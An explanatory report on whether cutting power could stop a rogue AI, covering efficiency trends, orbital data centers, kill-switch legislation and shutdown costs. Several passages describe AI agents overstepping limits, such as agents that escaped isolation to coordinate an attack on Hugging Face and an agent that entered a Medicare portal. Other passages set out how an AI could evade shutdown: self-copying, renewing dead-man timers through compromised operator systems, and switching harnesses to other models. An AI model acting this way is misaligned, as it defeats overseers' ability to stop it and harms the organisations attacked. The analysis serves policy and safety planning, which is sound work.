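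### Why the trend may not reach small systems

These gains may be much smaller at small scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern methods with LSTMs, an older kind of network since replaced by the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In a run of about 10¹⁵ calculations, the total gain was about 8-fold. At 10¹⁶ it was perhaps 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware. Extrapolating to 10²³ gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, according to Epoch AI's essay on the drivers of progress, because the advantage of the newer methods grows with the size of the run.

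Somebody who shrinks a training run to fit in a basement would therefore lose part of the gain that was supposed to make that possible. In its essay, Epoch AI uses this study to estimate a rate of 2.23 times a year at 10²³ calculations. At that rate, the 100 MW run would still need about 1.8 MW after five years. But the study's largest experiments used only 10¹⁸ calculations, so this estimate is itself a very long extrapolation.

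The progress may also depend on large data centers. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team from the University of Chicago reports that the biggest past advances took a lot of computation to develop and test. Distillation also requires a large model for the smaller one to learn from. If people shut down those data centers, the known methods would still work on small machines, but new ones might arrive much more slowly. An AI system that had escaped to a few servers would be limited to roughly what it already knew, unless it could make discoveries with far fewer experiments than human researchers need.

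### Why running a model is a separate question

Cheaper training doesn't make a model cheaper to run by the same factor. For a standard model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training data, training takes about 6*ND* calculations, while running it takes about 2*N* per token. If developers cut the parameters and the data equally, a reduction of 7,776 times in training computation (five years at 6 times a year) reduces the cost of each token by only

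$$\sqrt{7{,}776} \approx 88\ \text{times}.$$

If the whole gain came from needing less data, the model would take as much compute to run as before. Developers can also use more compute in training to get a model that needs less to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the amount of training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown by a factor of about 3.1 a year since 2022.

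Prices are a poor measure of energy use. Epoch AI says the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. But prices also fall when companies compete or sell at a loss.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 small models on eight kinds of accelerator, using about a million questions, and divided each model's accuracy by its measured power draw. The best ratio rose by a factor of 5.3 between 2023 and 2025, or about 2.3 a year. Better models accounted for a factor of 3.1 and better chips for 1.7. Accuracy per unit of energy rose more, by a factor of 18, because newer chips also finish sooner.

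The small models of 2025 matched or beat a large model on 71.3 percent of the questions, up from 23.2 percent for those of 2023. But most of the study used single questions with single answers, and a takeover would presumably require long plans in which one mistake can make the whole plan fail. Accuracy per watt can also be misleading, since two models that each get half the answers right don't add up to one that gets them all right.

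### How far open and home-run models trail

An AI system doesn't have to shrink a frontier model itself if companies publish models nearly as good. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. That gap was eight points on Epoch's index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models* reports that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so the true gap may be closer to eight months.

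The gap in hacking ability matters more here, because a rogue system would probably have to break into computers to get hardware. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this gap in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months for a newer model, GLM-5.3. CAISI, the US government's testing center, judged the earlier GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

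Models that run on home computers are further behind the frontier. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Such a card draws around 575 W, less than a microwave oven. Epoch AI adds that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests.

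An escaped system would also have to get its files onto new machines and keep running there. In tests up to 2025, AISI found that models were improving quickly at the separate skills needed to copy themselves, but mostly in simplified settings, and they were still unreliable at the harder steps.

If these lags hold, a capability that first appears in a gigawatt data center will run on a 10 kW server within a year, and perhaps on a gaming card not long after. Electricity would limit access to each new capability only for that period. People could use that time to fix security holes, for example, but they would have to do it again for the next model.

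### What large systems can do that small ones can't

AI's total power use is still rising quickly. Epoch AI says the power needed to train a frontier model was doubling every year as of 2025, and the record for a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Chips become 40 percent more efficient each year, but that isn't enough to offset this growth. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* forecasts that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. Developers have used the efficiency gains to build more capable models, and they wouldn't pay for all this electricity if a few servers worked just as well.

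The strongest systems also spend more computation on each task. AISI's hardest published hacking test for this comparison is a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, compared with 2.5 million for one of AISI's narrower tasks. An attempt with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85 at list prices. An attempt with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about $1.19 but didn't get as far.

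Even so, the attempt's $1.19 cost is a bad sign for anyone relying on electricity as a check. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, $1.19 buys about 12 kWh, enough to run a 10 kW server for a little over an hour. Unless DeepSeek sells its model below cost, the attempt used less energy than that, so a small system could try many times.

A small rogue system would face defenders with much more computing power. Ten servers could run about 900 copies of a model, while a 1 GW site could run 9 million, or fewer copies of a better model. If both sides needed computing power equally, the defenders would have an advantage of 10,000 to one. They would also have the newest models, which the rogue system might lack.

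This is a good argument against assuming that a system on a few servers could overpower everyone else. It is less convincing when an attack is much easier than the defense. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000. The defenders already had the fixes, so more computation wouldn't have helped them much. They needed to deliver the fixes to users faster. The defenders' AI systems also have to be trustworthy. If they share the rogue system's goals, the extra 9 million copies would help the rogue system instead of the defenders.

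### The capability threshold

The dispute about power is a dispute about how capable an AI system would have to be to take control, or at least to survive and grow, while people and other AI systems resisted it.

The best open-weight models of late 2026 seem unlikely to be capable enough to be dangerous, since people have been running them on their own machines for months without losing control of anything important. If they were, the first server would need about 10 kW, and cutting off a gigawatt site would do little once the files had spread. If the threshold is far above today's frontier, only the largest sites could reach it at first. People could prevent that by cutting the sites' power, provided they recognized the danger before anyone copied the files.

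The level of capability that makes a system dangerous may also change over time. For some dangers it is roughly fixed, because a model that can design a deadly pathogen doesn't become less dangerous when other models improve. As computing becomes more efficient, a small system would eventually be able to run such a model. Success at hacking, persuasion and making money depends more on the competition. A system that could have beaten the defenses of 2026 might fail against those of 2028, so a small system might never catch up if defenders kept improving.

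Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if AI systems can improve their own software fast enough without more chips, hardware limits won't stop them from becoming extremely powerful. In that case, even a very high threshold would give little protection. The evidence that big advances need big experiments counts against the paper's argument, but it comes from human researchers using today's kinds of algorithm. Byrnes's guess about a single graphics card assumes a different kind of algorithm, so trends in language models can't show whether he is right.

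## Data centers in orbit

A data center made of satellites would be easy to find, since militaries and hobbyists track nearly everything that size in orbit, but no technician could reach it to switch off the power. A small AI system on the ground is hard to cut off for a different reason, which is that people may never find it.

Several companies want to build data centers in orbit, mostly to avoid the wait for land, permits and grid power. Each satellite would carry solar panels, AI chips and radiators, and exchange data with other satellites and the ground by laser or radio. The satellites would get the most sun in a dawn-dusk orbit, a path over the poles that follows the line between day and night. A satellite there almost never enters the Earth's shadow, so it needs little or no battery. Its panels can be up to eight times as productive as panels on the ground, according to Google Research's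 *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*. Cooling is harder than on land because, with no air or water to carry heat away, the satellite can shed it only as infrared radiation.

### What has flown and what is on paper

Google's Suncatcher research project launched its first satellite on October 1, 2026. The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026) reports that the satellite carries four of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and generates up to 1 kW. It can run only one chip at a time, for about 20 minutes. In late October it used the open-weight model Gemma 4 to write a haiku, which it sent to the ground. Google plans to launch two satellites linked by laser in 2027, and its long-term design has clusters of 81 satellites flying within a kilometer of each other.

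The American startup Starcloud ran an Nvidia H100 chip, which draws at most 700 W, in orbit in late 2025. It also plans a 200 kW satellite, Starcloud-3. The Next Web reported that a 200 kW satellite would launch in October 2026, but the company appears to have missed that date.

China launched the first batch of a computing constellation in May 2025 (Libnanews, *SpaceX*, 2026). The batch had 12 satellites, and the developers have talked of 2,800. Each satellite can do about 744 trillion simple operations per second, less than half as many as one H100 chip, so its chips probably draw a few hundred watts.

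SpaceX has by far the largest plan but hasn't launched any of it. In January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio links of American satellites, to approve up to one million satellites for the system it now calls Starmind. SpaceX's *Starmind* page describes the first design, AI1, as 70 meters wide, with an average computing power of 120 kW and a peak of 150 kW. That is about the power of one Nvidia server rack, according to TechSpot (2026). Musk has promised a first launch in the last quarter of 2027 and many more in 2028, according to The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre*.

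| Project | In orbit by late November 2026 | Filed or announced |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Suncatcher | One satellite, up to 1 kW | Two linked satellites in 2027, later clusters of 81 |
| Starcloud | One satellite, probably under 1 kW of computing | Satellites of 200 kW |
| Chinese constellation | At least 12 satellites, probably a few hundred watts each | 2,800 satellites |
| SpaceX, Starmind | None | Up to one million satellites, 120 kW each on average |
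| Blue Origin, Project Sunrise | None | 51,600 satellites, awaiting FCC approval |

All the chips in the middle column together probably draw less than 10 kW, about as much as one AI server on the ground.

The FCC approved SpaceX's application on November 25, 2026, with conditions. International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) reports that the agency accepted the company's plan for limiting debris from satellites below 600 kilometers. SpaceX must file a final plan before it deploys satellites any higher. That requirement could apply to the whole constellation, because the example layout in SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) puts every satellite between 686 and 1,002 kilometers.

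SpaceX's deadlines are one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and the full million by 2040. If it left the first satellite until the deadline, it would then have to add nearly 137 a day for two years. The whole world launched just over 4,000 new payloads in 2025, or 11 a day, according to Libnanews. Amazon's satellite division told the FCC that the full plan could take centuries. SpaceX may not intend to launch the full million. Operators sometimes request more satellites than they plan to launch, to keep their options open, according to HeadTopics' *FCC Authorizes SpaceX to Deploy Up to 1 Million Starmind Data Center* (2026). SpaceX once asked for 42,000 Starlink internet satellites and has about 11,000.

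### Panels and radiators for a megawatt

Sunlight near the Earth carries about 1,360 watts per square meter. If panels turn 20 percent of it into electricity, 1 MW of chips needs

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000\ \text{W}}{1{,}360\ \text{W/m}^2 \times 0.20} \approx 3{,}700\ \text{m}^2,$$

about half a soccer field. Quartz (2026) gives AI1's panels an output of 250 watts per square meter, which works out to 4,000 square meters.

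Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat in the chips. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power $P$ that a flat radiator of area $A$ sheds from its two sides at absolute temperature $T$:

$$P = 2\,\varepsilon\,\sigma A T^4.$$

Here $\sigma$ is $5.67 \times 10^{-8}$ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power, and $\varepsilon$, the emissivity, measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator. With an emissivity of 0.9 and a radiator at 330 kelvin (57 °C),

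$$A = \frac{10^6}{2 \times 0.9 \times 5.67 \times 10^{-8} \times 330^4} \approx 830\ \text{m}^2.$$

Heat from the Earth adds perhaps a tenth to this, and pumps and radios also need some power. A radiator's heat output rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so at 300 kelvin it would have to be nearly 50% larger.

SpaceX's design seems consistent with this. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* reports that each satellite would have 110 square meters of double-sided radiator. To shed 150 kW, the radiator would have to run at about 67 °C, which is warm but not unreasonable for liquid-cooled chips.

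New Atlas also says the panels produce up to 250 kW, while Quartz says 150 kW. The orbits may explain the difference. In SpaceX's example layout, half the satellites don't fly over the poles and would spend up to 35 minutes of each 100-minute orbit in shadow. Each of these would need batteries and about 240 kW of panels to keep 150 kW of chips running continuously.

Supplying 1 GW in orbit would take 3.7 square kilometers of panels and 0.83 square kilometers of radiators. Ember's design for a constant gigawatt on the ground would need about 30 square kilometers of panels at the same efficiency, so orbit requires much less panel area. But it would also take about 8,300 AI1 satellites. At the 70 kW of computing per ton that SpaceX claims, they would weigh roughly 18,000 tons in total, more than 40 times as much as the International Space Station.

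### The cost case

Google estimates that orbital computing could become competitive around 2035 if launch prices fall to about $200 per kilogram. The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* puts current prices at $1,500 to $2,900. SpaceX's weight figure shows where the $200 comes from. At 70 kW per ton, each kilowatt weighs 14.3 kg. If the satellite lasts five years, launching it costs

$$\frac{14.3\ \text{kg} \times \$200\ \text{per kg}}{5\ \text{years}} \approx \$570\ \text{per kilowatt per year}.$$

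A data center on land that pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour spends about $700 a year for each kilowatt of continuous power. In orbit, the same power costs $4,300 to $8,300 a year at today's launch prices.

This comparison covers only the costs of launch and electricity and leaves out the cost of the satellite. Thomas estimates AI revenue at $10,000–12,000 per kilowatt per year, so a company that couldn't get power on land might pay for orbit well before the two costs were equal. But Foxconn's figure of $47 billion per gigawatt for a data center on land comes to about $9,400 per kilowatt per year over five years. If the hardware cost the same in orbit, adding today's launch prices would turn the profit into a loss.

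Cheap launches depend on Starship, SpaceX's reusable rocket, which was still making test flights in November 2026. Google's researchers estimate that it would have to fly 1,800 times to bring costs down the way SpaceX's earlier rockets did. At one flight a day, that would take five years. SpaceX warned investors that orbital data centers rely on unproven technologies and may never be commercially viable (Reuters, *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*, 2026). Companies have to list such risks and do so partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't a forecast, but it is far more cautious than Musk's public statements.

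Radiation looks like a smaller obstacle than expected. When Google put a TPU in a proton beam, its memory began to behave irregularly at about 2,000 rad, while a shielded chip should receive 750 rad in five years, according to BestMediaInfo's *Google outlines ‘Project Suncatcher’, a space-based AI data centre plan*. Single particles can also flip bits and corrupt data undetected. Google's tests suggest that this hardly matters for inference but is a bigger problem for training, where an error can spread through the whole run.

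Repair is the other common objection. TechBriefly (2026) writes that every component has to work flawlessly for its whole life, because nobody can fix it in orbit. That is too strict for a constellation, which can lose satellites one by one and carry on. When Meta trained LLaMA 3 on 16,000 chips, it recorded about 220 faults in chips or their memory in 54 days, a rate of 9 percent a year. If every such fault permanently disabled a chip, 62 percent of the chips would still work after five years:

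$$0.91^5 \approx 0.62.$$

Many of Meta's chips presumably worked again after a reset, so the real loss could be smaller. But a leak in a cooling loop would disable a whole satellite, and nobody has run a 100 kW computer in orbit long enough to know how often such leaks happen.

### Who could still stop the chips

No utility or gas company supplies these satellites, so the operator has to send a shutdown command instead of opening a breaker. SpaceX would normally send commands by laser through Starlink, with radio as a backup when the lasers fail. Either way, the command works only if a computer on the satellite receives it and carries it out. If software blocks the command, the operator has a fallback only if engineers built one in before launch.

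They could do this fairly cheaply. A simple receiver, separate from the AI's computers, could cut power to the chips when it gets a signed command. Or a timer could switch the chips off unless the operator renewed permission every day. Many spacecraft already have timers that put them into a safe mode if they hear nothing from the ground for too long. A timer would also stop the chips if contact were lost, but an AI system that controlled the operator's computers on the ground could keep renewing permission.

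International radio rules already require satellites to be able to stop transmitting on command, but there is no such rule for their processors. According to New Atlas, the FCC's conditions for Starmind cover orbits, backup frequencies, debris and deadlines, but not shutting down the chips.

People could also leave the chips running but cut off their communications, since an AI system that can't send anything to the ground can't do much there. Starmind would send its data through Starlink, and Starcloud has ordered Starlink lasers for its own satellites, so SpaceX could isolate both by refusing to relay their traffic. Governments would then depend on SpaceX's cooperation and on its routing software still working.

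Governments have weaker tools. They can refuse permits for ground stations on their territory, but Libnanews points out that this doesn't stop a satellite from flying overhead. Some of SpaceX's competitors plan to send data straight to the ground by laser, which radio licenses generally don't cover. Isolating an orbital data center would also have to be quick. According to ISS Tracker's *Starcloud orders Starlink lasers for orbital data center network*, each of Starcloud's laser terminals has a speed of up to 25 gigabits per second, fast enough to move a terabyte of model files in just over five minutes.

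If the operator refused to help, force would be much harder to use than on land. Police can drive to a data center and make the staff shut it down, but a government would need a missile or another spacecraft to stop a satellite. The United States, Russia, China and India have each destroyed one of their own satellites in a test, but a gigawatt of AI1s would consist of 8,300 satellites. China's 2007 test left more than 3,000 trackable pieces of debris. Shooting down even a few dozen satellites could make those orbits dangerous for everyone, so no sensible government would do it on suspicion alone. It would do better to send police to the operator's control center, if the satellites still responded to commands from there.

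An AI system in orbit would still depend on people for upkeep. If satellites last five years, a gigawatt constellation needs about 1,700 new ones a year, or 36 Starship flights if each carries 100 tons. People build the satellites, fuel the rockets and run the launch sites. The AI system couldn't salvage spare panels and chips from abandoned buildings, so it would have only the hardware it was launched with. But if people stopped all launches, the constellation would lose capacity over several years, which is too slow to help in an emergency.

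### How much capacity would matter

A single AI1 satellite could run perhaps a thousand copies of a large open-weight model. That capacity alone hardly changes the argument, because a rogue system could more easily rent the same computing power on land.

A few hundred satellites would be more worrying. At 120 kW each, 200 of them would supply 24 MW, enough to run about 200,000 copies of the AI, and no police force could reach them. About 8,300 satellites would match the power of the largest data centers on land.

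Early constellations would be much better at running finished models than at training new ones. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that SpaceX's satellites will fly too far apart to share processing effectively. Google's tight clusters are meant to solve this, but 81 satellites with AI1's power would have just under 10 MW, a tenth of what the largest known training run draws. Developers would still have to train frontier models on land, where people can cut the power.

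A gigawatt of data center capacity in orbit by 2030 looks unlikely, since it would take about 180 full Starship loads and the rocket is still in testing. A few hundred satellites by then are possible if Starship works and Musk's schedule slips by no more than a year or two. Regulators who want those satellites to have an independent cutoff should require it before the first launches, planned for late 2027, because nobody can add the hardware after launch.

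## Whether people would find the right sites and cut the power in time

Apart from satellites and computers too small to find, almost every AI system running today gets its electricity through a breaker or a gas valve that somebody could reach. To stop a misaligned AI this way, people have to get through six steps, and each can fail:

1. Notice the danger. The AI system may hide what it is doing, or its operators may mistake an attack for an ordinary fault.
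2. Attribute it to a particular AI system. Human hackers or a foreign government may look just as likely.
3. Locate the machines. The system may be running in several data centers, or on computers it has broken into.
4. Obtain authority. The person at the breaker may want an order, and officials may disagree about who can give it.
5. Act at every site. A single operator who refuses or doesn't answer the phone leaves a copy running.
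6. Keep the power off. The owner is losing money, a court may intervene, and the model's files are still on the disks.

Suppose that each step has an 80 percent chance of succeeding in time, and that the steps are independent. The chance of completing all six is then

$$0.8^6 \approx 0.26.$$

A breaker that worked perfectly at every site would raise the chance of success only to 33 percent, because the other five steps could still fail. The 80 percent figure for each step is invented, but most of the steps have little to do with electrical equipment.

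### Days to detect, seconds to disconnect

The best-documented case so far occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate through a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

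The attack lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. Even if operators could open a breaker in ten seconds, nine days passed between the start of the attack and its attribution, enough time for an AI system to copy its files elsewhere hundreds of times.

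For the four days after July 16, Hugging Face knew about the attack, but the company that could stop the agents didn't know that those agents were responsible. Hugging Face could have protected its own servers by cutting their power, but the agents would have kept running. A larger disaster would probably get attention sooner, though people would also be more confused about its cause.

Another case took even longer to detect. In June 2026, an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, and nobody discovered this until August, one to three months later.

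People can also cut the power when no AI is attacking. In November 2026, a series of outages disrupted email, air travel and banking in the United States. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports that officials investigated and concluded that neither a cyberattack nor a coordinated foreign operation caused them. If the government had treated the outages as an AI attack and disconnected data centers, it would have made the outages worse for no reason.

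Nobody has settled how much evidence should trigger a shutdown. In a 2025 RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear thresholds for an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

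### What officials lacked in RAND's exercises

RAND has also explored how American officials might handle a much bigger emergency. In spring 2025, it began four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues describe in *Infinite Potential* (2025). Each two-hour run had 11 to 14 participants, 50 in all, who played the president's senior national security advisers. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

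At the start, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the story, the participants learn that the attackers are AI agents acting on their own. By then the agents have spread around the world and begun to take control of factories.

Attribution dominated the discussion because the participants' preferred responses to China and to a rogue AI were incompatible. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had attacked, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread. But they would have taken some measures whoever was responsible, including isolating data centers that might be compromised. So a government may not need to identify the attacker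 before it cuts off a suspicious site, as long as it can tell which sites are suspicious.

In every run, the participants questioned whether the United States could shut down vulnerable equipment on a large scale. They didn't know what options existed for switching off only the riskiest systems, and they wanted a list of the infrastructure to unplug. They also wanted a plan for identifying compromised machines and shutting them down, and said the government had neither thought this through nor built the capability. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into equipment, since an AI system might already control the software. In one run, participants pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telecommunications they would need to coordinate a response.

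The exercises are better evidence about which preparations are missing than about how a real crisis would go. The participants had not prepared and had no technical staff to call. The scenario also gives the AI system a week's head start, so by the time anyone knows it exists, it is probably too late to stop it by cutting off one or two sites. But a week is less time than OpenAI took to trace the July attack.

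### Finding the machines

If an AI system runs only on its developer's servers or on rented ones, locating it is fairly easy, because the company's records show which data centers it uses. Nicolas Papernot, who studies AI security at the University of Toronto, told AFP that whoever deployed an agent can stop it by denying it computing power. But if an AI system had spread itself as a computer worm, people would have to stop every copy "device by device by device", he said in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*

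The parts of an agent can also be in different places. An agent consists of a model and a harness, which is a program that gives the model instructions and carries out the actions in the model's output. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, points out that a harness can be as short as 20 to 30 lines of code and run almost anywhere. If one company's model goes offline, the harness can send the task to another company's model. Cutting the power to the data center that runs the model might therefore stop the agent for only a few seconds.

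Whether the replacement is equally dangerous depends on where the harmful goal came from. If it was in the harness's instructions, the new model might pursue the goal too, or it might refuse. If the first model developed the goal itself, a different model probably wouldn't share it, so the power cut would have worked.

### Who would hold the switch

The US government has already made a company turn off access to its AI. In June 2026, it used an export-control order to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable models. According to Mondaq, Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled access for everyone, and British customers lost the models without warning. The order worked because Anthropic obeyed it. It restricted access to the models but didn't require anyone to turn off chips.

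Legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed laws written for AI emergencies. None was in force in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who decides, and who acts | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | The homeland security secretary orders; the AI company acts | The model, or access to it |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Blocked in the Senate in September; a House version followed | Developers would have to install a shutdown capability | The AI system |
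| California's recommendations | Need new state legislation | State officials order if the company refuses to act; the company acts | The model |
| UK amendment | The government rejected the idea in September | A minister orders; the data center operator acts | The AI system or the whole data center |

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the most detailed American text. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it ten days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Those companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. In an emergency, the homeland security secretary could order them to take these steps after consulting the commerce secretary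 and the director of national intelligence. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime.

The act contains nothing about electricity, on-site generation, utilities or gas suppliers. An order about a model at Abilene would bind OpenAI, but not the utility or the operator of the gas plant. Cutting the power would be most useful if OpenAI tried to comply and found that its controls no longer worked, but the act wouldn't let the secretary order the people who operate the breakers to do it.

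The act also has gaps in the steps before an emergency order. The secretary could give an order only after an incident had occurred. An incident would not have to involve deaths, since hiding a capability from a monitoring system would count. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. The definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the act would cover something like the Hugging Face case, which began inside a test with an unreleased model.

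The penalties may be too small as well. The government could sue a company that defied an emergency order. It could also fine the company up to $20 million a day, but only after a hearing. By Thomas's estimate of AI revenue, a 1 GW data center earns about $30 million a day, so the fine alone wouldn't make it unprofitable to keep a large site running.

Lieu wanted the House to pass the act before the session ended on January 3, 2027. Democrats will control both chambers after that, which should help a new version. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act failed to get a fast vote on September 16. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that Tom Kean Jr., also a Republican, introduced a bill of the same name in the House eight days later.

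California has moved a little faster. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on September 18 that gave experts until November 16 to recommend changes to state law but did not require a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that would have required some developers to be able to fully shut down their models. The experts recommended letting the state order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to show that they can shut their models down, and report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. A shutdown order would take effect immediately, and the company could challenge it in court afterwards, according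 to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Unlike the federal bill, it could apply to an imminent threat.

Only the British proposal clearly covers buildings as well as models. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister close a data center if its AI posed a catastrophic risk. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, operators would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. Closing a data center presumably includes stopping its generators, so the proposal would cover on-site power, at least indirectly. But the government would have to give the operator as much notice as possible, and an AI system that read the operator's email would get the same notice.

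The British government rejected the idea of a kill switch for dangerous AI in September, arguing that blocking dangerous models in Britain would do little if they remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). This is a good objection to blocking access to a foreign model, but it is weaker when the dangerous system is running in a British data center, because closing the building stops those chips even if other copies survive. In October, the government proposed its own clause, which would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026).

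Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates objects to the debate. He told NBC News that AI systems can't yet seize computers and make themselves impossible to shut down, and he wants mandatory monitoring instead. Monitoring would help people notice an attack and identify its source, which is where the nine-day delay occurred in the July case. But a government that noticed an attack on the first day would still need someone with the authority to stop it.

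### One site or a whole region

A government that can't find the right machines might consider cutting off everything. In November 2025, RAND published *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study of what one country could quickly do about a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. It considers an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI tools that would fight the rogue system. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none is reliable and all could do catastrophic damage.

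The electromagnetic pulse would come from a nuclear weapon exploding high above the atmosphere. The radiation drives electrons through the thin air below, which produces a burst of radio energy and creates strong currents in wires. In 1962, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb 250 miles above the Pacific, and the pulse put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 900 miles away. A pulse over a modern country could cause a huge blackout and burn out some transformers. Data centers with shielding and their own generators might keep working.

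Shutting down the internet would isolate the copies of the AI system without stopping them. A government might attempt a shutdown by interfering with the protocols that networks use to pass traffic to each other. But 112.ua reports that the internet has so many cables and alternative routes that disconnecting it could be practically impossible. Using specialized AI against the rogue system would do less damage to bystanders than a shutdown, but the specialized AI would need access to the same computers as the rogue system, and people would have to trust it.

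Vermeer was studying the worst case, but he later said that a kill switch for one building or data center "could be trivially easy", perhaps as simple as pulling a plug. Blacking out the surrounding region would be a much worse option, because the target would be among the last places to stop. Homes, traffic signals and elevators would lose power immediately. Mobile phone towers typically have batteries for a few hours, and the officials trying to organize the shutdown would start to lose phone service soon after that. Water pressure may fall within a day, and people who rely on medical equipment at home would need help long before then. Most data centers would meanwhile keep running on their own generators.

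The blackout of August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, most of them for less than two days. The two governments' investigators cited estimates that it cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion, and epidemiologists later attributed about 90 deaths in New York City to it.

These costs affect how sure officials need to be before they act. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is genuine, *D* the damage that a timely shutdown would prevent, and *C* the cost of the shutdown. Cutting the power is worthwhile if

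$$p > \frac{C}{D}.$$

Suppose a misaligned AI would do $100 billion of damage if it weren't stopped. Shutting down a 1 GW site for a day costs its owner about $30 million, so it would be worth doing if the alarm had a 0.03 percent chance of being genuine. A blackout costing $7 billion, the middle of the estimates for the 2003 blackout, would require a 7 percent chance, about 230 times as high. This comparison counts only money and assumes that the blackout would stop the AI, which is doubtful.

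Dependence on AI raises *C* for a single site too. If hospitals, banks and government offices all use the model that runs there, lost revenue is only a small part of the harm from a shutdown. Papernot expects computing power to become harder to use as a kill switch because legitimate services would stop along with the dangerous one. When *C* is higher, officials wait for better evidence. In the meantime, the AI system can copy itself, which makes a shutdown less likely to work, and more services may come to rely on it, which raises *C* further.

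A data center operator bears most of *C* when the alarm is false but only a fraction of *D* when it is genuine. Vermeer argues that it might never be rational for operators to use a kill switch if they aren't liable for the damage caused by failing to use it. He also thinks that government staff would find it harder than the operator to act quickly and with enough certainty. Making operators liable might therefore help more than giving officials new authority, though it wouldn't help if the operator had been deceived.

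### Keeping the power off

Cutting the power stops the chips but doesn't erase the model. Its files stay on the disks without electricity, so the same system can start again when the power returns. Somebody has to check the machines before then, and that could take far longer than the shutdown.

Investigators also need the files to find out what happened. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the company to preserve the model's weights and the records of what the model did. These would be safest on disks with no network connection, but the act doesn't require that.

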